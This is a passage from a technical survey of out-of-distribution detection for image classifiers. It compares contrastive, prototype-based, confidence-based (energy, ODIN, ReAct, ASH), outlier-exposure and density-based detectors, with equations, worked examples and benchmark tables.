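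Using $k = 1$ would be riskier. If the training set also contained one stray image at 57 degrees, the outlier would be only 0.03 from its nearest neighbour and would pass as in-distribution. Its second-nearest neighbour would still be 0.60 away.

Scaling matters because ID images tend to have longer feature vectors than outliers, as Tack and colleagues found. Suppose a training vector has length 20. An ID vector with the same direction and length 30 is 10 away from it, while an outlier vector with length 16 that points 25 degrees to one side is only 8.7 away. After all three are scaled to length 1, the distances are 0 and 0.43, so the outlier is now farther away than the ID image. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, scaling lowered the FPR95 by 61 points.

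### Contrastive and ordinary features compared

Sun and colleagues applied the score to networks trained with the supervised contrastive loss and with cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table averages results over five sets of outliers for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

| Training loss | Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
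|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 37.9% | 86.5% | 87.4% | 55.5% |
| Cross-entropy | Nearest neighbour | 29.2% | 94.6% | 54.7% | 84.4% |
| Supervised contrastive | Mahalanobis | 16.5% | 97.2% | 63.2% | 80.1% |
| Supervised contrastive | Nearest neighbour | 11.1% | 97.9% | 38.5% | 90.9% |

Contrastive training lowered the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. In contrastively trained models, replacing the Mahalanobis score with the nearest-neighbour score lowered the FPR95 by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger gain on ImageNet to its greater number of classes and more complex data, which make the Mahalanobis score's Gaussian assumption less realistic.

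The comparison of losses isn't entirely fair, because the contrastive network for CIFAR-10 trained for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy network for 100. Some of the 18 points could come from the longer training. The ImageNet average also combines opposite results on different outliers. Contrastive training cut the FPR95 on iNaturalist's plants from 59.8% to 30.2%, but raised it on textures from 10.9% to 15.6%.

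On the harder task of distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the contrastive network with the nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 38.8%, compared with 39.9% for Winkens and colleagues' much larger network.

Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding $r_k$ is equivalent to applying the best possible decision rule with estimated densities instead of true ones. The proof assumes that outliers are spread evenly over the regions where ID images are rare. Near-OOD images probably violate this assumption, since they cluster around the classes they resemble.

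Their values of $k$ were 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images per class, so the thousandth neighbour may be among the farthest members of the nearest class. With $k$ that large, the score is closer to a distance from a whole class than from similar images.

### Memory and time

The detector has to store the training features. For ImageNet, these are about 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. For CIFAR-10, they are 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers each, or about 100 megabytes. A single covariance matrix for the ImageNet features would need only about 17 megabytes.

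Keeping a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors reduced the storage to about 105 megabytes. With $k$ lowered in proportion, from 1,000 to 10, the FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. Scoring an image took 10.5 milliseconds with all the vectors and 7.0 with 1% of them. Softmax probability also took 7.0 milliseconds. The Mahalanobis score took 28.3 milliseconds on the same contrastive network, so it was slower than the nearest-neighbour search, though it used less memory.

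Another option is to score many test images together. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) matches a whole set of test images to the training images at the lowest total distance. An ID image matches a few training images closely, while an outlier's matches are spread over many. The paper reports an AUROC 14.12% higher than that of the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. However, the method needs a set of test images, so it doesn't suit systems that must decide about each image as it arrives.

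### CIDER and one prototype per class

The supervised contrastive loss compares images only with others in the same batch. CIDER, which Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, compares each image with a *prototype* for every class. A prototype is a vector of length 1 that represents the class. One term of the loss draws images towards their own prototype, and the other spreads the prototypes apart. With $K$ classes, $\mu_c$ for the prototype of class $c$, and $u_i$ for the projected vector of image $i$, scaled to length 1, they are

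$$L_{\text{compact}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(u_i^\top \mu_{y_i}/\tau)}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} \exp(u_i^\top \mu_c/\tau)},$$

$$L_{\text{disperse}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \log \left( \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{c' \neq c} \exp(\mu_c^\top \mu_{c'}/\tau) \right).$$

Here $y_i$ is the class of image $i$. The prototypes follow the images as training changes the network. Each time an image of class $c$ comes up, the update moves $\mu_c$ slightly towards $u_i$ and scales the result back to length 1:

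$$\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha \mu_c + (1-\alpha) u_i}{\lVert \alpha \mu_c + (1-\alpha) u_i \rVert}.$$

If $\mu_c$ is $(1, 0)$, the image's vector is $(0, 1)$ and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the new prototype is about $(0.99, 0.11)$, a turn of about 6 degrees. A value of $\alpha$ close to 1 stops a few unusual images from moving a prototype far.

The first term already pushes images away from the wrong prototypes, but this effect soon weakens. Suppose there are 100 classes, the temperature is 0.1 and every image sits exactly on its prototype. If every pair of prototypes has a similarity of 0.3, the first term is only 0.09, and making the prototypes perpendicular lowers it to 0.004. The same change lowers the second term from 3 to 0, so the second term keeps pushing the classes apart after the first has almost stopped.

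The number of classes limits how far apart their prototypes can be. Two prototypes can point in opposite directions, and three can be 120 degrees apart, but 100 equally spaced prototypes can be at most 90.6 degrees apart.

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, compare CIDER with earlier detectors on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-34. CIDER's average FPR95 over five sets of far OOD images was 47.0%, compared with 60.2% for the supervised contrastive loss with the nearest-neighbour score. CIDER lowered the FPR95 from 49.0% to 16.2% on one set of scenes, LSUN, but only from 80.7% to 79.8% on another, Places365.

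### Several prototypes per class

A single prototype suits a class whose images look alike. Suppose the images of a class form two groups on the circle, such as faces at 0 degrees and side views of the same animal at 90 degrees. Their average direction is 45 degrees, where the class has no images. Training with one prototype draws both groups towards 45 degrees, along with any outliers that share features with both.

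PALM, from Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives each class several prototypes. An image needs to be close to only some of them. The probability that image $i$ belongs to class $c$ becomes

$$p(c \mid u_i) = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}^{c} \exp(u_i^\top \mu_{c,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{c'} \sum_j w_{ij}^{c'} \exp(u_i^\top \mu_{c',j}/\tau)},$$

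where $\mu_{c,j}$ is the $j$-th prototype of class $c$ and the weight $w_{ij}^{c}$ says how strongly the image belongs to it. The main loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the correct class. In each batch, a balancing procedure sets the weights so that every prototype of a class gets a similar share of the images. Without it, one prototype might attract them all. A second loss draws prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

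On the CIFAR-100 benchmark above, PALM lowered the average FPR95 from CIDER's 47.0% to 33.4%. Researchers have to choose the number of prototypes by hand, which Lu and colleagues describe as a limitation. PALM used six prototypes for every class in this benchmark.

### Letting the number vary

Two papers from 2026 choose the number of prototypes separately for each class. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first examined a PALM network trained on CIFAR-100 and found that 55 of its 600 prototypes nearly coincided with a prototype of another class. The pairs included leopards and tigers, roses and tulips, and buses and trains.

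Their method, APEX, sets the numbers before training. It passes the training images through DINOv2, a large vision model that other researchers had already trained, and fits mixtures of Gaussians to the features of each class. It then picks the number of Gaussians $J$ that minimises

$$N_J \ln n_c - 2 \ln \hat{L}_J,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of images in the class, $N_J$ is the number of parameters in the mixture and $\hat{L}_J$ is the likelihood of its best fit. More Gaussians fit the images better but also add parameters, so a class gets another prototype only if the improvement is worth the cost.

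Choosing the numbers this way lowered the average FPR95 from 33.4% to 30.1% and removed all the near-coincidences. APEX also adjusts the Mahalanobis score to give more weight to classes with compact, well-separated prototypes, which lowered the average to 29.3%. However, the figures for the five sets of outliers average 27.7%, so one of the numbers in the table must be wrong. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, APEX had an FPR95 of 32.4%, compared with 33.9% for PALM.

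The match between each class and its number of prototypes may contribute nothing to the improvement over PALM, although Peng, Zhou and colleagues credit it. In their control experiment, they shuffled the chosen numbers among the classes and got an FPR95 of 30.8%, which is already 2.6 points better than PALM. Restoring the correct match gained only another 0.7 points, less than the result's reported spread of 1.3 points.

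The other method, PID, changes the number of prototypes during training. It splits a prototype in two when its images are much more spread out than those of the other prototypes in the class. Later it removes prototypes that are too close to another class relative to their own. In one run on CIFAR-100, the total rose to 726 and then fell to 168, an average of fewer than two per class. If every class kept at least one, at least 32 classes ended with exactly one. Having fewer prototypes in the right places may therefore matter more than giving every class many.

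Peng, Yu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 25.3% for PID, 8.1 points lower than PALM's. More than half of that gain comes from one outlier set, iSUN, where the FPR95 fell from 41.6% to 18.5%. The result also depends on how spread out a prototype's images must be before PID splits it. The factor below expresses this threshold as a multiple of the class average.

| Splitting factor | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
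|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 34.7% | 33.4% | 36.7% | 25.3% | 38.6% | 42.2% |

PID beats PALM only when the factor is 2.0. Peng, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the factor needs precise tuning, which is a serious problem for a detector whose users don't have the outliers in advance. Without splitting or removal, their network had an FPR95 of 43.0%, almost 10 points worse than the PALM result they compare against, so the ablation makes the two mechanisms look more useful than the comparison with PALM does.

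The results for APEX and PID are the authors' own. The papers share a first author and use identical CIFAR-100 figures for earlier methods, but neither compares its method with the other's. (Independent rankings come later, with the benchmarks.)

### Better on far outliers, worse on near ones

The same experiments include CIFAR-10 as near OOD data for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The far OOD columns give averages over five sets of outliers.

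| Method | Far OOD FPR95 | Far OOD AUROC | AUROC against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 83.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised contrastive, nearest neighbour | 60.2% | 86.1% | 75.9% |
| CIDER | 47.0% | 87.2% | 73.3% |
| PALM | 33.4% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| PID | 25.3% | 93.9% | 67.7% |

Each step down the table improves far OOD detection and worsens detection of CIFAR-10 images. We would expect this if making the classes more compact removes details that separate them from similar new classes. But the methods also differ in other ways, and CIFAR-10 is only one set of outliers, so this isn't proof.

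Peng, Yu and colleagues report the best average for PID over four sets of near-OOD images. Its lead depends on ImageNet-R, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs on which PID reached an AUROC of 96.0% and PALM 92.9%. On ImageNet-FIX, another such set, PID scored 80.4% and PALM 80.5%. PID's advantage may therefore come from the resizing method rather than the content of the images.

### Adding outliers to the loss

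All the methods so far train only on ID images. Seifi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2024), in *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, add outliers from another dataset, as outlier exposure does for ordinary classifiers. They first train a network with the supervised contrastive loss, then fine-tune it for 50 epochs with three additional terms:

- The first draws the encoder's features for each ID image towards a prototype of its class.
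- The second pushes outliers away from ID images in the projection head's output.
- The third pushes the encoder's features for outliers away from all the class prototypes.

If $u_o$ is the projected vector of an outlier, the second term is the average over outliers of

$$\log \sum_{i} \exp(u_o^\top u_i/\tau),$$

where $i$ runs over the ID images in the batch. The OOD score of a new image is its highest similarity to any prototype.

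No term pulls the outliers towards each other, since they may have nothing in common except being unfamiliar. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite and treats all outliers as one extra class. Because images collected from the web usually include some from the known classes, the method uses the logits to sort the extra images into likely ID, likely OOD and uncertain, and leaves out the uncertain ones.

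Seifi and colleagues use photographs of textures as outliers. For cases without such data, they also make artificial outliers by mixing the features of an ID image with the most similar features from another class. The mixing weight comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Nearly a fifth of the weights therefore fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, which puts those outliers very close to a real image's features or beyond them.

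One of their ten test sets also consists of textures, which favours the network trained on textures. The table gives the average FPR95 over all ten sets and, recalculated from their results, over the other nine.

| Training | CIFAR-10, all ten | CIFAR-10, no textures | CIFAR-100, all ten | CIFAR-100, no textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.0% | 22.8% | 69.7% | 69.2% |
| Supervised contrastive with prototypes | 14.5% | 14.5% | 55.4% | 54.2% |
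| With artificial outliers | 13.5% | 13.1% | 51.3% | 51.0% |
| With real outliers | 12.0% | 12.8% | 51.0% | 50.9% |

Most of the improvement over cross-entropy comes from contrastive training. With the textures left out, real outliers add 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, hardly more than artificial outliers do. A larger and more varied set of outliers might work better than textures. The extra epochs alone don't explain the gain on CIFAR-10, because fine-tuning without outliers left the FPR95 at 14.5%.

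How the loss uses outliers also matters. Seifi and colleagues fine-tuned the same contrastive network with a loss designed for ordinary classifiers, which uses outliers to adjust the logits. The average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 14.5% to 25.0%, mostly because it rose from 3.7% to 65.0% on one set of scenes. The same procedure helped slightly on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy network had an AUROC of 79.2% and the supervised contrastive network 73.1%. Artificial outliers left the contrastive network's AUROC at 73.1%, and real ones lowered it to 71.0%.

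## Comparison with confidence-based detectors

Several contrastive detectors did worse than plain softmax probability on near-OOD images, even though softmax probability has well-known faults. Other confidence-based detectors correct some of those faults without changing the trained network. Contrastive training is worth the extra computation only if it outperforms these detectors.

### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

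Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so an image that fits every class badly can still get a high probability for one class if it fits that class less badly than the others.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that distance from the training data doesn't cure this and can make it worse. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Most of the image classifiers discussed so far are of this kind. The argument has four steps:

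1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions.
2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The path $\alpha x$ can't re-enter a region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region.
3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The gap between two logits therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
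4. As the gaps grow, the probability of the winning class approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in the last region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. It does not cover the rare directions in which two classes tie for first place. If the logits of two classes are $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the softmax probability of the first class rises from 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$.

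Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit helps. They scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of 8.1, and then clipped the pixels to the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of these images.

### Energy and the maximum logit

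One remedy is to score the logits before softmax removes their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the negative of a quantity they call the energy:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\ell_k/T}.$$

With the temperature $T$ set to 1, the energy score has no parameters to tune. Suppose one image has the logits 10, 6 and 5, and another has 5, 1 and 0. The gaps between logits are the same, so the maximum softmax probability is 0.98 for both. The energy scores are 10.02 and 5.02, so a threshold of 8 accepts the first image and rejects the second.

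In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. At $T = 1$, the two scores are related by

$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \ell_k - s_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference that a detector could use.

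On a network trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the softmax score with energy lowered the average FPR95 over six sets of outliers from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the AUROC on photographs of textures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. The FPR95 on textures still improved, from 59.3% to 52.8%, so energy must accept more textures than softmax at some stricter thresholds.

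Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, but training doesn't guarantee this. The usual classification loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy score but not the loss. The network could add a different number for each image. Energy works when training happens to raise the logits of familiar images, as it often does in practice.

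The energy score can also fail on distant inputs. If the logits are $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the score rises as $\alpha$ grows, and the detector treats the input as increasingly familiar. If they are $-\alpha$ and $-2\alpha$, the softmax probability still approaches 1, but the energy score falls and the detector rejects the input.

The *maximum logit* is simpler still:

$$s_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_k \ell_k.$$

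The energy score at $T = 1$ is always between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log K$. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposes the maximum logit for datasets with many similar classes. If a dog could be either of two breeds, both breeds may have a logit of 10. The maximum softmax probability is then at most 0.5, even though the network has clearly recognised a dog, while the maximum logit is still 10.

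For a network trained on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. More than half of that gain came from detecting computer-generated blobs. On scenes of other kinds, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and the FPR95 rose from 88% to 89%. On CIFAR-10, whose classes overlap less, the average AUROC rose by just 0.14 points.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keep the softmax but change what goes into it. Their detector, ODIN, first divides the logits by a large temperature $T$, often 1,000:

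$$p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{\ell_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

It then changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the winning probability, and uses that probability for the changed image $\tilde{x}$ as the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\!\left( \nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x; T) \right), \qquad s_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_k p_k(\tilde{x}; T).$$

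The high temperature helps with familiar images that resemble a second class. Suppose a network with ten classes gives an image of a dog the logits 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for everything else. An outlier gets 5 for one class and 0 for the other nine. At $T = 1$, the dog scores 0.73 and the outlier 0.94, which is the wrong order. At $T = 1{,}000$, they score 0.1008 and 0.1005, which is the right order, though the gap is small.

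At high temperatures, the order depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which is 9 for the dog and 5 for the outlier. A single logit close to the largest has little effect on that average. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes using this average gap on its own as a score, after finding that outliers tend to have flatter logits.

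The pixel change helps because it has a stronger effect on ID images. For a small $\varepsilon$, it raises the log of the highest class probability by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images than for outliers, even outliers that start with the same softmax score.

ODIN detects distant outliers far better than those similar to the training data. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes. ODIN lowered the FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7% on crops of ImageNet photographs, but only from 84.1% to 81.1% on the other 20 CIFAR-100 classes.

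*ODIN* chooses the temperature $T$ and perturbation size $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each set of outliers, though it reports that the choice of outliers for tuning seems unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses $\varepsilon$ without outliers and trains the network to produce a temperature for each image.

### Shaping the activations

The next group of methods changes the features just before the network computes its logits. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, observed that outliers often produce a few very large values, or *activations*, in the last feature layer, while ID images produce more even ones. A few large activations can be enough for a large logit. ReAct caps each activation $z_j$ at a constant $c$,

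$$\bar{z}_j = \min(z_j, c),$$

and then computes the logits and usually the energy score as before.

Suppose a logit is the sum of ten activations. An ID image has ten activations of 0.9, which add up to 9.0. An outlier has nine of 0.2 and one of 7.4, which add up to 9.2. Clipping each activation at $c = 1$ leaves the ID image's logit at 9.0 and lowers the outlier's to 2.8.

Sun and colleagues set $c$ so that 90% of ID activations fall below it, a percentage they chose using images of random noise. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this cap lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%. Capping at the 80th percentile gave 41.5%, and capping at the 65th gave 74.6%, which is worse than no cap. The 90th-percentile cap also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%. A system can avoid that loss by using the original activations to classify the images it accepts.

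ASH, from Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, does nearly the opposite. For each image, it removes the smaller activations in a late layer, often 90% of them, and simplifies or adjusts the rest. It needs no statistics from the training data. One version multiplies the activations it keeps by

$$\exp\!\left( \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the largest activations}} \right).$$

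SCALE, a later method, applies this kind of multiplication without removing any activations. Suppose an ID image has the activations 3, 3, 2 and 2, an outlier has 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the factor depends on the total and the sum of the two largest. Both totals are 10, but the two largest add up to 6 for the ID image and 8 for the outlier, so the factors are $\exp(10/6)$, about 5.3, and $\exp(10/8)$, about 3.5. If the winning logit is the sum of the activations, SCALE raises it from 10 to about 53 for the ID image and 35 for the outlier.

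ReAct shrinks large activations and ASH keeps only the large ones, yet both can help detect outliers because they penalise images whose total activation comes mostly from a few units. Both methods depend on outliers having this pattern, which can change with the network's training or architecture. Krumpl and colleagues found that activation-shaping methods often performed at or near their best on the ordinary ResNet-50.

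Architecture also matters for simpler scores. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that energy did worse than softmax probability on MLP-B, an ImageNet network with a different design. In *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) note that many detectors perform poorly when moved to another architecture.

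### Outlier exposure

If outliers are available before deployment, training can lower the network's confidence on them directly. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the classification loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{ID}}\left[ -\log p_y(x) \right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\ \text{outlier}}\left[ -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x') \right].$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. This term is lowest when the network assigns an outlier a probability of $1/K$ for every class. Minimizing it is meant to make the network's predictions uncertain for other outliers too.

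Liu and colleagues also tried an energy-based version, which penalises ID images that score below one limit and outliers that score above another. They fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 network for ten epochs with a large, varied collection of small web images, excluding those that also appear in CIFAR. The average FPR95 was 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy version. Supervised contrastive training with the nearest-neighbour score had reached 11.1%, though with a different network and a slightly different set of tests.

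Such results depend on which outliers the network sees in training. Hein and colleagues used a similar loss with noise and scrambled images as the outliers. The table lists AUROCs for softmax probability before and after training with this loss.

| Training data | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar noise | 82.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 85.0% | 97.8% |
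| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 71.1% |

Training on noise was enough for the network to detect house numbers as out-of-distribution, but not unfamiliar animals and vehicles. Even its detection of noise was fragile. When Hein and colleagues slightly adjusted noise images to raise the CIFAR-10 network's confidence, the AUROC fell from 100% to 3.2%. Training on the adjustments that raised confidence most increased it to 99.9%, but left the AUROC against CIFAR-100 at 85.2%.

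Outliers that lie closer to the training classes should teach finer distinctions. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) uses a generator network to make such outliers. Using natural images as outliers doesn't guarantee success on near OOD data. In Winkens and colleagues' comparison, outlier exposure did worse than plain softmax probability on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. They also object that examples marked as OOD can be hard to collect.

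### Logit normalisation

Training can also target confidence without using any outliers. Once a network classifies an image correctly, it can lower the ordinary loss further by scaling up all the logits. For example, doubling logits of 5, 1 and 0 lowers the loss from 0.025 to 0.0004, although the network has learned nothing new about the image.

*Logit normalisation* removes this incentive. It divides the vector of logits $\ell$ by its length before computing the loss:

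$$L_{\text{norm}} = -\log \frac{\exp\!\left( \ell_y / (\tau \lVert \ell \rVert) \right)}{\sum_{k} \exp\!\left( \ell_k / (\tau \lVert \ell \rVert) \right)}.$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $\tau$ is a temperature. The two sets of logits above now have the same loss, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the direction of the logits. Contrastive losses also ignore vector length, because they use cosine similarity. Logit normalisation can make confidence less extreme, but it still doesn't reward the network for keeping features that aren't needed to separate the labelled classes.

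### What each approach needs

The main practical advantage of confidence scores is that they work on a classifier someone has already trained.

| Detector | Retraining | Class labels | Outliers | Stored for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, maximum logit, energy | None | Yes | None | Nothing |
| ODIN | None | Yes | Some, for tuning | Two settings |
| ReAct | None | Yes | Noise, for tuning | One cap |
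| Outlier exposure | Fine-tuning | Yes | Many, for training | Nothing |
| Joint training (Winkens and colleagues) | 1,100 to 1,200 epochs | Yes | None | A mean and covariance per class |
| SSD | Full contrastive training | No | None | One mean and covariance |
| Supervised contrastive, nearest neighbour | Full contrastive training | Yes | None | Training features |

Winkens and colleagues' CIFAR-100 detector needs about 15 gigabytes of storage if it keeps all 100 covariance matrices in full, because each matrix covers 6,144 features and takes about 150 megabytes at four bytes per number. Energy needs only the logits, which the classifier computes anyway. ODIN stores almost nothing but is slower, because it has to compute a gradient and then run the network again on the changed image.

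Contrastive training is the better fit when the images have no class labels, because confidence scores come from a classifier, which needs labels to train. It also has an advantage when the labels leave out distinctions that matter for detection, because capping activations or adjusting the temperature can't recover a distinction that the encoder didn't learn.

### Hard images and unfamiliar ones

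A confidence score may be low because the image belongs to no known class, or because it belongs to a known class but is hard to classify. Flagging both kinds of image is an advantage for catching mistakes. If a blurred photograph could show either a mole or a melanoma, a doctor should look at it, even though both conditions were in the training data.

The sensitivity of confidence scores to difficult images is a drawback for recognising new classes. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 images, of which 10 show conditions absent from training. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images sends about 50 familiar ones for review, along with at most 10 new ones. Any detector with that threshold flags about 50 familiar images, but with a confidence score they will mostly be ones that the classifier finds difficult. Reviewing them may prevent wrong diagnoses, but it won't help find new conditions.

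Detectors that measure distance in feature space are less affected by images that are ambiguous between classes, because a photograph halfway between two breeds of dog can still lie close to many training images. Krumpl and colleagues found that misclassified ID images reduced OOD detection performance much more for softmax probability than for the nearest-neighbour score. For the same reason, the nearest-neighbour score was worse at finding the classifier's mistakes.

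The two kinds of detector also fail on different outliers. A confidence-based detector accepts an outlier that has a strong feature of one class, even if the rest of the image is unlike the training data. A distance-based detector can reject such an image if the encoder has preserved the unusual parts, but it tends to accept new classes that lie among the known ones, such as pickup trucks when the detector was trained on cars and trucks.

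### Comparisons on the same network

Sun, Guo and Li computed several scores on the same ordinary classifiers, which separates the effect of the score from the effect of training. The figures are FPR95s averaged over six outlier datasets for the CIFAR networks and four for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 56.7% | 80.7% | 67.0% |
| ODIN | 31.1% | 66.2% | 56.5% |
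| Energy | 35.6% | 71.9% | 58.4% |
| Energy with ReAct | 32.9% | 59.6% | 31.4% |

Changing only the score removes more than half of the false acceptances that softmax probability produces on ImageNet. ReAct accounts for most of that reduction, but it improves on energy by less than 3 points on CIFAR-10, where ODIN does slightly better.

This is the strongest evidence for confidence scores, which also did better than a contrastive detector on ImageNet. Sun, Ming and colleagues tested their nearest-neighbour score on the same four kinds of outliers. Both papers report the same figures for the Mahalanobis score on an ordinary ResNet-50, so they appear to have used the same network and test images. The table compares FPR95s, with the two sets of scenes averaged.

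| Training | Score | Plants | Scenes | Textures | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Energy | 55.7% | 62.1% | 53.7% | 58.4% |
| Ordinary | Energy with ReAct | 20.4% | 29.0% | 47.3% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary | Nearest neighbour | 59.8% | 74.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | Nearest neighbour | 30.2% | 54.1% | 15.6% | 38.5% |

ReAct needs no retraining, has a better average than the contrastive network, and is well ahead on plants and scenes. On textures, it accepts about three times as many outliers. That difference comes from measuring distance in feature space instead of using the logits. Contrastive training doesn't explain it, because the nearest-neighbour score does even better on textures with the ordinary network.

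The two scores fail on different images, so combining them makes sense. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines a part that shapes activations with one that measures distance. The shaping part did poorly on textures, and the distance part made up for it. Together they had an FPR95 4.9 points lower than SCALE's.

Confidence can be the better score for near-OOD images, even after contrastive training. When Sehwag and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, softmax probability beat the Gaussian score by about 6 AUROC points on the same contrastive features.

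## Comparison with density-based detectors

A density-based detector estimates the training distribution's density at a new input and rejects the input if that density is low. This seems close to the definition of the task, and it needs no class labels. The method fails in a surprising way on pixels but works much better on a network's features, and most contrastive detectors apply it to features.

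### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

*Generative models* learn to produce new images like their training images, and some of them can also compute a density for any given image. One example is Glow, a *flow*, which converts an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ with equally many coordinates, in a way that it can reverse exactly. Training makes these vectors resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of the image is then

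$$\log p(x) = \log p_{\text{Gauss}}(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|,$$

where the last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed densities for other images. The table gives these densities in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

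| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.46 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.39 |
| A single constant colour | 0.59 |

The model gave house numbers a higher density than the animals and vehicles it was trained on. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of 1.07 bits per value makes the density of a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical test photograph. A detector that rejects low-density images would accept the house numbers and reject the test photographs.

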